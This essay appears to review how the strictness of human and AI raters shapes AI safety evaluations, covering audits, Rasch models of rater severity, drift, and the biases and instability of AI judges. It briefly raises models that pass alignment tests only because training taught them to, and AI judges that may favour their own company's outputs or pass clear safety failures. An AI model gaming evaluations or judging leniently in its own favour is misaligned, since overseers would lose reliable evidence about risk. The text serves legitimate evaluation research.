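Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on the trend in earlier models, which these results seemed to fit, and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. A forecaster who expected a sudden leap in ability would have had less reason to be reassured by the trend.

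These documents show where auditors used judgment, but not whether the auditors are anxious or relaxed. Access and incentives could also explain the judgments. METR describes its October review, which relied only on Anthropic's internal report, as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says none of its own conclusions changed during the process. But when companies can veto audits, the public may see a favourable selection of them, even if every auditor is fair-minded.

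### Would other experts make the same calls?

Nobody seems to have given several teams of auditors the same file and compared their verdicts. The nearest substitute is a test of how experts judge proposals for safety research, which, like auditing, involves deciding what an experiment could reveal about a model. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals generated by an AI model from 1 to 5. They discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, with one preferred in each pair.

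Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time. If two researchers each have a 77% chance of matching the benchmark on any pair, and their disagreements with it are independent, they will agree with each other only about 65% of the time.

Even that is probably more agreement than auditors reach in ordinary practice. The benchmark includes only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs on which agreement was high. This makes its answers easier to defend, but it leaves out the close calls, which auditors still have to judge. On the other hand, one commenter worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and they might have agreed more if they'd had several days. The study didn't ask about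 priors, so it can't show whether researchers who expected more danger from AI preferred different proposals.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra worked on a METR investigation but writes in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should be able to read the report, reach their own view and judge whether the auditor did a competent job, without having to trust the auditor's judgment on hard scientific questions.

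Under Bayes' rule, a verdict of "low risk" combines the auditor's evidence with their prior. A reader who shares the auditor's low prior and treats the verdict as new evidence counts that prior twice. If the auditor reports the evidence itself, readers who start at a 1% or a 30% probability of danger can each update their own estimate.

Companies' secrets limit how far this can go. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the public got the verdict without much of the evidence behind it. An auditor in that position could at least publish its estimates from before and after it saw the secret evidence. Readers would then know how much the evidence had changed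 one informed group's estimate, and how much of the verdict came from the group's prior beliefs.

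## Can strict and lenient evaluators be put on one scale?

An auditor can state a prior, which readers can allow for, but raters usually give only verdicts, so researchers have to infer each rater's strictness from those. Comparing flagging rates isn't enough, because a rater who flags half the outputs they review may be strict or may have received worse outputs. Examiners who mark essays have the same problem, and they use a statistical model that estimates the markers' harshness and the essays' quality together.

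### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in a 1989 book, predicts each step up a rating scale. For one output, one question and one rater:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater chooses category *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that they choose the category just below it. The left-hand side is therefore the log-odds of the higher category. The four terms on the right share one unit, the logit:

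- θ is the harmfulness of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A post has to be worse to get a "yes" to "does this support genocide?" than to "is this disrespectful?", so the genocide question has a higher δ.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ is the threshold of the category, or how hard it is to reach category *k* from the one below.

"Severity" can be confusing here because it means a tendency to give low scores, whatever the scores measure. A severe rater on a harm scale is therefore lenient, being less inclined to flag content. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the word this way for hate speech. When high scores indicate quality, a severe rater is a harsh critic. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense for summaries of news articles.

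Suppose raters answer one yes-or-no question, with δ and τ both at zero. A strict rater has a severity of −0.5 and a lenient one has a severity of +1.0. For an output with a harmfulness of 0.5, the strict rater's log-odds of flagging are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. That is odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. The lenient rater's log-odds are 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, or 38%. Here are the same two raters on other outputs:

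| Harmfulness of the output | Strict rater flags | Lenient rater flags | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| −1 | 38% | 12% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 35 |
| 2 | 92% | 73% | 19 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

The strict rater's odds of flagging are about 4.5 times the lenient rater's in every row, but the difference in verdicts is large only for borderline outputs.

With more than two categories, the model gives the log-odds of each category over the one below it. Suppose the options are "none", "mild" and "serious" harm, with thresholds of −1 and +1. For the output at 0.5, the strict rater's log-odds are 2 for "mild" over "none" and 0 for "serious" over "mild". "Mild" is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as "none", and "serious" is as likely as "mild", which gives probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%. The lenient rater's probabilities are 33%, 55% and 12%.

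Once researchers know each rater's severity, they can calculate the score each item would have received from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, calls this a "fair average" and calculates it from 12 selected raters. The average severity of the two raters above is 0.25, so the fair probability of flagging the output at 0.5 is 56%, whichever of them judged it.

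### How the model separates harm from strictness

Software fits the model by searching for the values of all its terms that make the actual ratings most probable. It can estimate a rater's strictness without already knowing which outputs are harmful, because an output's harmfulness cancels out when two raters of the same output are compared. If they judge independently, the probability that the strict rater flags the output and the lenient one passes it, divided by the probability of the reverse, is *e* to the power of the difference in their severities. Here that is *e*^1.5, or about 4.5, for every output.

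Suppose the two raters disagreed on 55 of the outputs they both judged, and the strict rater flagged 45 of those while the lenient rater flagged the other 10. The ratio of 45 to 10 implies a gap of 1.5 logits, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.2. If they had disagreed on only 11 outputs, split 9 to 2, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0 to 3. Outputs on which the raters agree don't help estimate the gap, so a benchmark of blatantly dangerous requests, on which they would mostly agree, is poorly suited to measuring strictness.

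The method needs raters to share items, directly or through a chain of other raters. If two groups of raters never judge the same outputs, you could make one group's outputs one logit more harmful and its raters one logit more severe without changing any prediction. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) recommends three to five raters per output and enough overlap to connect everyone. Some datasets already have usable overlap. The two experts who labelled SalamahBench both judged 500 prompts before dividing up the rest, and those 500 could show whether one was stricter and by how much.

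Scores are also less precise when few raters judge each item. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, simulated essay marking in which true ability had a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the ability estimates was 0.32 when all five or ten raters marked every essay, 0.47 with three raters per essay and 0.55 with two. Errors would probably be larger with real ratings, because Uto generated the scores from the same model he used to analyse them.

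Comparing AI systems can take even more ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that for many common metrics, five to ten responses per item are too few. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between having more outputs rated and having more raters for each one. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* discusses this trade-off.

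### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The model's main application to harmful content is a study of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues recruited 11,143 crowdworkers in the United States to rate the comments in 2019, as they describe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They asked ten questions, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, rather than only whether a comment was hate speech. The model combined the answers into one score for each comment, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

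Each worker rated 26 comments. Six came from a reference set of 70, which the researchers had chosen to illustrate seven levels of hatefulness, ten for each level. The other 20 came in groups of four that spanned the expected range of hatefulness, and each group went to four workers. This design linked all the workers in a single network. It also ensured that nobody saw only mild or only vicious comments, which would have made that worker's severity harder to estimate.

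Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comments' scores, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, and the same figure for the raters' severities. The high figure for raters means that they differed in severity by much more than the error in estimating it, not that they agreed. Some raters were therefore measurably stricter than others in this task.

Both figures may be somewhat too high. A worker who misreads a sarcastic comment will probably misread it on all ten questions, so ten answers about one comment contain less information than ten separate judgments. Each worker also did everything in one sitting, typically 49 minutes long, so the data can't show whether a strict worker would still be strict a month later.

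*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement that was poor by the usual standards, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for all ten questions. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a problem, because two raters with very different severities should answer differently. They want each rater to interpret the questions consistently. They also point out that raters can agree closely because they share a bias.

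As in the chatbot studies, cleaning the data may have removed some sincere raters with extreme thresholds. The researchers measured how random each rater's answers were relative to the model's predictions, and dropped raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform. They also dropped people who worked too fast, failed to notice which groups a comment targeted, or had extreme severities. That left 8,472 raters, or 76%.

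The workers reported their politics, religion and other background characteristics but didn't complete a personality or risk questionnaire. A similar study that added one could test the effect of temperament better than most existing work does. The researchers would compare each trait with the rater's estimated severity instead of their raw flagging rate, which depends partly on which comments they received.

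### Correcting ratings of AI outputs

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected several years ago for summaries of news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries by 19 sources, most of them AI systems, from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. The version they used gives each rater their own category thresholds, so it can also identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale, as one of the harsh raters did.

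The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first and a system trained on human-written summaries ranked second. After correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both, and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

That explanation is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each system because they couldn't get a joint model to work. Each model has its own zero point, and they don't explain how they aligned these points. Some of the change in ranking may therefore come from the method rather than the raters. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It measured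 the quality of summaries rather than safety, but a safety team could fit the same model to harm scores.

The correction would matter more when different raters judge different systems. Suppose a strict panel tests one chatbot and a lenient panel tests another. If both chatbots produce outputs with a harmfulness of 0.5, and the panels resemble the two raters in the earlier example, the first chatbot will seem to fail 73% of the time and the second 38%.

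### When strictness changes

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole job, but raters can become stricter or more lenient over hours or days of work. Researchers call this rater drift. If a developer tests one version of an AI model in March and the next in June, and the raters have become more lenient in between, the newer version will look safer than it is.

Uto extends the model by giving each rater a separate severity for each day or session. The extended model assumes that each severity is the previous one plus a random change, and it estimates how large those changes tend to be for each rater. In simulations with two raters per essay, this reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28, compared with a version that treated a rater's severity each day as unrelated to the day before. The gain was smaller when more raters marked each essay.

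Uto also recruited five people for a real marking task and told them to mark in odd ways, such as getting harsher every day or mainly using the middle scores. A developer could test its own monitoring of raters the same way, since a system that misses deliberate drift will probably miss accidental drift too.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds an effect that makes a rater's severity on the current item depend partly on the level of the previous one. Suppose this effect is 0.3 for a rater who has just read a very harmful output at +2. Their severity rises by 0.6 for the next output, and their chance of flagging a borderline one falls from 50% to about 35%, because it looks mild by comparison. The model also lets raters get better at telling items apart with practice, or worse as they tire. Its main demonstration uses judgments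 of smells, so the size of these effects for harm ratings is unknown.

Estimates of drift would also help research on temperament. A lasting disposition can't explain strictness that varies from day to day, so only the stable part of each rater's severity is worth comparing with personality scores. A developer can estimate the stable part by randomising the order of outputs and including a few of the same ones in every session.

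### Calibrating raters

An organisation can also try to make raters more alike before they start. It can give them written rules, practice items with feedback, and anchor examples, which are outputs with an agreed score and the reasons for it.

There is little good evidence on how much any of this changes harm ratings. The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed well after intensive training, but they also had a detailed rubric and a common employer. The three psychiatrists still disagreed widely after a 90-minute calibration session. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large differences in severity among professional markers of educational tests. Those markers are highly trained, but many also stay in the job for years, and people who can't adapt to the rubric may leave.

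A fair test would randomly assign new raters to written rules alone or to rules plus practice, then compare how much the raters differ in severity and how consistent each one is. Practice might teach raters to apply their own standards more consistently without bringing those standards closer together.

Changing the scale is easier than changing the raters. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the researchers reduced the possible answers to the genocide question from five to two and shortened the scales for most of the other questions. Sachdeva and colleagues report that inter-rater agreement (alpha) then rose on every question, with large increases for violence and dehumanisation. Some of this increase is automatic, since raters can't disagree about distinctions that no longer exist. But if raters can't use those distinctions consistently, removing them loses little information.

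Many organisations mix gold items, whose correct answers they know, into raters' work without saying which items they are. This detects careless work well when the answers are obvious. On a borderline item, though, the "correct" answer depends on the threshold of whoever chose it, so a sincere rater with a different threshold fails.

tianpan.co's *The Annotator Calibration Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends telling raters which items are anchors and reviewing the agreed labels every quarter. When a label changes, it advises against comparing results from before and after the change. This is practical advice rather than a research finding, but it does treat the agreed label as a decision that someone can revise.

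Outliers can also reveal problems in the guidelines, as the psychiatrist who gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries did by exposing a gap in the rubric. *Identifying Annotator Bias*, by Amidei, Piwek and Willis, proposes a method from the same family of models for spotting unusual annotators, and suggests using the results to improve the guidelines.

Vignettes work differently from gold items because they don't need correct answers. Everyone rates the same few invented cases, and researchers use the ratings to learn how each person uses the scale. Suppose two raters both give a chatbot's reply a 3 out of 5 for harm, and they have also rated three vignettes:

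| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1: a rude remark | 1 | 2 |
| Vignette 2: bad advice about a mild illness | 2 | 4 |
| Vignette 3: a dangerous drug dose | 4 | 5 |
| The chatbot's reply | 3 | 3 |

Raters A and B gave the reply the same score, but A thinks it is more harmful than the bad advice and B thinks it is less harmful. With gold items, a researcher would have had to decide which rater was right about the vignettes.

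This method assumes that raters interpret the vignettes the same way, and that they use the scale the same way for real outputs as for invented ones. The first assumption fails if, say, one rater knows that the drug dose in a vignette is lethal and another doesn't.

### Setting the threshold by policy

Calibration can make raters' thresholds more alike without making them right. An organisation can instead decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and publish the ratio. Suppose a company judges that missing usable bomb instructions is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless answer, and that missing a crude insult is as bad as blocking a harmless joke. The threshold rule then gives 1% for bomb instructions and 50% for insults.

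Raters may find it hard to apply a 1% threshold in their heads. It would be simpler if they estimated the probability of harm and the company applied the threshold. An anxious rater and a relaxed one who gave the same estimate would then produce the same verdict. Raters' estimates could still differ, but the company could check some of them against the facts, for example by having a chemist test whether the instructions would work.

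A rater who knows the threshold can still misreport their estimate to get the result they want. If 10% triggers a flag, someone who wants an output blocked can write 15% instead of an honest 8%. The company could make this harder by not telling raters the threshold for each category, even if it publishes the thresholds later.

The harmfulness score from a Rasch model can't replace the probability estimate, because a score of 0.5 describes how an output compares with other outputs and raters, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. To apply a cost ratio, a company would first need to find out how often outputs at each score cause harm, perhaps by investigating a sample. Without that information, it can still choose a reference rater and flag every output that rater would flag more often than not. Under this rule, the company would flag an output scored 0.5 if the reference rater had a severity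 of 0, and pass it if the severity were 1.0.

Sachdeva and colleagues describe an automated version of this. Researchers can train a neural network on the comments and each rater's severity, then use it to predict how a rater of any chosen severity would score a new comment. Someone has to choose that severity and can be asked to justify the choice.

Some benchmarks already leave room for such choices. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) released their annotation guidelines and a grading system that users can adjust for different purposes. The developers said nobody should use this early prototype to assess real systems. But open guidelines and grades let outsiders dispute where the line falls, which they can't do if raters never write it down.

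Setting thresholds by policy reduces their number from one per rater to one per type of harm, and lets other people see what they are. Temperament can still influence them, since cautious managers may choose a higher ratio than relaxed ones.

### When the strict rater is right

Correcting for strictness treats it as error, but a strict rater may have noticed a harm that everyone else missed. Because its zero point is arbitrary, the model can show that one rater is 1.5 logits stricter than another but not which of them has the better threshold. A fair average only adjusts scores to the panel's average strictness, so if most of the panel underrates a danger, the corrected scores will underrate it too.

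Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, reject the term "annotator bias" in favour of "sensitivity". A bias is a departure from the truth, and they argue that hate speech often has no agreed truth to depart from. They consider some sensitivity desirable, such as the kind that protects marginalised groups, and reject the kind that supports white supremacy. An estimate of an annotator's severity would be the same kind of number in both cases, so telling them apart takes a moral judgment.

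The model can also make an expert look unreliable. Suppose nine laypeople and a virologist rate laboratory protocols. The laypeople flag those that sound frightening, and the virologist flags those that would work. The model infers harmfulness mostly from the laypeople's ratings, so the virologist's look random. A check for erratic raters, like the one in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, might then remove the virologist, who was the only rater who understood the material.

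The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. Mignemi and colleagues, among others, relax this assumption by giving each rater a slope as well as a severity. The slope corresponds roughly to sensitivity in signal detection theory, and the severity to the criterion. But the model still estimates harmfulness from the panel's own ratings, so it can't be used to identify a lone expert whose ratings differ from the rest. An organisation needs outside evidence to do that, such as outputs whose effects it has tested.

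A sensible compromise is for an organisation to publish raw and corrected scores together and investigate the outputs where the two scores lead to different verdicts. It can also correct scores towards the standards of a particular group, such as the people whom the harm would affect, instead of the average rater. Choosing that group is a value judgment, so the organisation should say who made the choice and why.

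### Strict about some harms only

A single severity value can also misrepresent raters who are strict only about certain content. For example, a rater might be lenient in general (severity +1.0) but strict about jokes that mock religion (severity −1.0). They have a 38% chance of flagging an ordinary output with a harmfulness of 0.5, but an 82% chance of flagging a religious joke that the rest of the panel considers equally harmful. If a quarter of their items are religious jokes, the basic model will give them a severity of about +0.5. It will then correct too little for their leniency on ordinary outputs and adjust their verdicts on religious jokes in the wrong direction.

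Researchers can tell when a single severity score describes a rater poorly by looking at residuals, the differences between the scores the rater gave and the scores the model predicted. For example, a rater's residuals might be mostly positive on religious jokes and negative elsewhere. Cong and colleagues average the size of the residuals across raters to find items that remain contentious after the model accounts for severity. In their data, human raters' residuals were larger than typical in 57% of judgments of a summary's coherence and 43% of judgments of its relevance.

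Researchers can also add the pattern to the model:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − μ

The new term, μ, is the rater's extra severity for one question or type of content. For the rater above, μ is −2 on religious jokes and 0 on everything else. If μ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the rater is selectively strict or lenient. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models as raters on the ten hate speech questions, and μ differed significantly from zero in 30 of the 90 pairings of model and question.

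Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether the human raters in the corpus were stricter about comments targeting one race than another. They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and about White people, then subtracted one severity from the other for each of 4,276 raters who had judged both kinds. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful category were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was White. For the typical White rater, the ratio was 0.97. On a borderline comment, a ratio of 1.42 would raise the chance of the higher category from 50% to 59%.

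Raters within each group varied widely, so race did not predict any one person's ratings well. Political views also predicted which comments people reacted to, and liberals were more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people. Giving each rater a single severity score would have hidden both patterns.

The researchers then gave each rater a separate term for each target group. Most of these terms were not significant, but raters had judged at most about six of these comments each on average, far too few to detect anything but an extreme preference. The result therefore doesn't show that most raters were even-handed.

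Suppose a rater gives yes-or-no verdicts on borderline outputs whose harmfulness is known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-logit difference in the rater's strictness between two types of harm, a study would need about 60 verdicts on each type. With ten types, that is about 600 verdicts per rater. A company with full-time raters could collect that many, but a typical crowdsourced study could only compare groups of raters.

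## Do AI judges remove the evaluator's temperament?

Measuring how strict each rater is about each kind of harm can take hundreds of verdicts per person. A developer can avoid this by replacing the raters with an AI judge, a language model that labels or scores another system's outputs. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) states that safety evaluation at scale now depends almost entirely on such judges. An AI judge doesn't get tired or fear losing its job, but it may still flag outputs more or less readily than a person would. For a model, "temperament" can only mean a stable tendency in scoring and implies nothing about feelings.

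### How strict are AI judges?

Sachdeva and Boudol compared their nine models with the human raters of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus on its 70 reference comments. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings, so that only the models' strictness could vary.

All nine models flagged more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 was the most lenient and the much older Llama 3.3 70B the strictest, with a gap of 1.09 logits between them. If GPT-5.4 had an even chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, Llama would choose it about 75% of the time.

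Across 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily (the correlation between capability and slowness to flag was 0.52). Capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in how readily models flag. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that more capable models may make finer distinctions, and that companies may have changed how they train models over time. The correlation can't separate these explanations, because the more capable models are mostly newer.

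The models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but less likely than their overall strictness would predict to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters said it called for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the severe questions more literally.

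Some evidence also suggests that AI judges are stricter than people towards AI outputs. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people relabeled as safe about 11% of the responses that an AI judge had flagged, and they overturned its "safe" labels less often. The 11% comes from only 76 flagged responses, though, and other AI judges have been more lenient than people.

### The same crisis, different verdicts

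The three judges in *aipsy-judge* mostly agreed about whether a conversation involved a crisis. They agreed much less about whether the chatbot had responded well. These are the shares of relevant messages that each judge marked as failures:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling a crisis | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 5.4% | 28.6% | 19.5% |
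| Giving safe advice | 1.5% | 4.1% | 15.3% |

A company that used Gemini as its judge would record about a third as many failures in handling crises as one that used Claude. But Gemini reported a crisis slightly more often than GPT did, so it wasn't missing the crises. In one conversation, a user was in immediate danger of self-harm. The chatbot replied warmly but gave no crisis resources and didn't involve a parent who was there. Gemini rated the chatbot's handling of the crisis 5 out of 5.

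A psychologist who had helped design the benchmark scored some of the same messages. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini's scores for crisis handling averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, while GPT's and Claude's were slightly lower. But this comparison covers only about 11 messages and one person, whose threshold may be unusual.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Models from the judges' own three companies had written the messages, so the researchers could check whether judges scored their own company's models higher. Gemini scored its own company's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT and Claude each scored their own company's messages about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. The researchers conclude that only Gemini favoured its own company's models.

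However, Gemini was lenient with everyone. The study's averages allow a rough calculation of how each judge treated the other companies' messages, assuming that they all use the same overall score:

| Judge | Difference from the other two judges on its own family's messages | Difference on other companies' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.56 |
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Claude | −0.12 | −0.89 |

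More than half of Gemini's apparent favouritism could therefore be general leniency. Gemini gave its own family's messages lower scores (4.14) than the others (about 4.77). Claude scored messages from the other judges' companies much lower than those judges did, but scored its own family's messages barely lower than they did. Relative to its usual standard, Claude therefore favoured its own family more than Gemini did.

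Even this doesn't establish favouritism. If Claude's messages were very good, all three judges would have scored them near the top of the scale, leaving little room for their scores to differ. A better test would compare the judges' scores for messages that several independent experts consider equally good.

### Is a judge's strictness stable?

A person's strictness counts as temperament only if it lasts, and the same should apply to a model. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by reversing the order of the questions, so that the question about genocide came first. The four least capable of the nine models then flagged comments significantly less readily. The largest change, in GPT-OSS 120B, would lower the chance of the more hateful answer on a borderline comment from 50% to about 35%.

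An AI judge can also give different answers to the same question. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge whether AI agents had behaved safely, using the setting meant to minimise randomness. Across three runs of the same prompt, pairs of verdicts differed 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. This noise is easy to measure because each run starts without access to the earlier answers.

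Updates can cause larger changes. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most generous averaged 30 points above them. Yet all the models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who checked only correlations would miss the 219-point gap.

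All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, by at least 19 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. If a safety judge changed this much between two tests, comparing the results would be as misleading as when human raters drift. One of the models also became unavailable partway through the study, which would prevent a developer from scoring new outputs with the same judge.

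The essay study also suggests that a model's strictness in one task poorly predicts its strictness in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only generous marker of the Portuguese essays. But it gave English essays much lower scores than trained human markers did, and in Sachdeva and Boudol's study it flagged hate speech most readily of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of 12 models on the Portuguese essays but only the sixth-harshest of 11 on the English ones. A model's strictness therefore depends on the task and the instructions it is given, so a developer can't use its strictness on essays to predict how it will judge a bomb-making guide.

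### Can instructions set the threshold?

If a judge's strictness depends on its instructions, a company might be able to write its chosen threshold into them. Weng and colleagues tested this with two versions of a safety policy that covered the same risks. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and counted any violation, while the lenient one used phrases like "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe.

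These judges clearly responded to the policy, but the percentages would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Ambiguous cases made up half of the researchers' main sample from this benchmark, but they are only about a tenth of the full benchmark.

Policy edits that should have made no difference also changed some judges' verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without altering them, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond its usual noise. Rewording the policy caused no changes beyond noise in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested. A company could therefore alter its safety record with an edit it considers cosmetic, although this may be less of a problem with more capable judges.

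Alloula and colleagues found much more resistance to instructions. They gave 13 judges a standard safety policy and two altered ones. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On prompts in four languages, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

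The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they were mostly applying a boundary learned in training. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 and didn't mention safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies, so they could follow those policies better than their safety verdicts suggested.

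The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Weng and colleagues mainly changed how much evidence of a violation the judge required, in cases chosen partly because they were ambiguous. Alloula and colleagues told judges to label content safe or unsafe when their training had probably taught them the opposite. A company may find it easier to make a judge more lenient in general than to make it accept one kind of content that it usually flags. The company can check whether a judge follows its policy by writing a few dozen test cases on which that policy and a typical one disagree.

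### Can a persona stand in for a person?

Developers can also try to reproduce human differences by telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven models that are now long out of date. With each persona, the models answered questionnaires about attitudes such as empathy and racist beliefs, then rated 626 tweets for offensiveness and racism. As a control, the researchers used 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant".

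The personas changed the ratings more than the rewordings of "helpful assistant" did. In most of the models, the links between attitudes and ratings also resembled those in people. For example, personas that considered hate speech more harmful generally rated tweets targeting Black people as more offensive.

But most models' personas treated tweets targeting Black people and tweets in African American English alike, which limits their use for studying bias. In Sap and colleagues' study, human raters with more racist beliefs reacted to the two kinds of tweets in opposite ways.

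In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) found a similar limit without using personas. GPT-4's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations matched the average human rating better than most individual raters' did. But when asked which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe, GPT-4 gave answers that had almost no correlation with the correct ones. A model can therefore predict the average rating well without being able to predict who would disagree with it.

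An AI judge prompted to be "cautious" or "risk-tolerant" could also exaggerate the effect of temperament. Weng and colleagues showed that asking for strictness can change a third or more of a judge's verdicts, but they changed the policy, not the judge's persona. A cautious persona with such a large effect would be unrealistic, because risk tolerance explained less than 1% of the differences in admissions among the Massachusetts emergency clinicians. A realistic persona would change few verdicts, mainly those that cautious people would judge differently.

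A fair test would give several hundred people a risk questionnaire and have them rate the same outputs as the persona-prompted judges. Researchers would then check whether cautious and bold people differ by as much as cautious and bold personas do, and on the same outputs. Showing the model examples of a person's ratings, as PluriHarms did, may work better than describing the person.

### Inferring a judge's unwritten policy

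Two judges can flag different things equally often. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, propose a way to find such differences from labels alone, for both human and AI annotators. They compiled 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. Under this model, a text is safe unless it contains concepts, or combinations of concepts, that the annotator tends to flag.

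To check the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly showed that the first copy flagged mostly drugs and the second mostly weapons.

Ordinary differences between judges are harder to identify. Each pair of the five older AI models tested disagreed on 10% to 20% of responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. But the models fitted to predict each judge's labels were wrong 17% to 29% of the time, so some apparent differences in the judges' policies may be errors in the fitted models.

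The method is still useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can check. Oesterling and colleagues applied it to human ratings of chatbot conversations and found that some raters flagged a conversation because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions were to judge the chatbot's reply. These raters would look strict in a count of flags, but they had misunderstood the task. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover.

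### One threshold for every output

An AI judge makes strictness much easier to measure because it can produce hundreds of verdicts quickly and cheaply, and can score the same anchor items after every update. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

Correcting a judge's average strictness doesn't make it accurate. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each model's average strictness reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, including any errors in the human scores. Having a model mark an essay several times made its score more stable, but the model was still less accurate than a second trained marker on most of the essay sets where Sunkavalli could compare the two.

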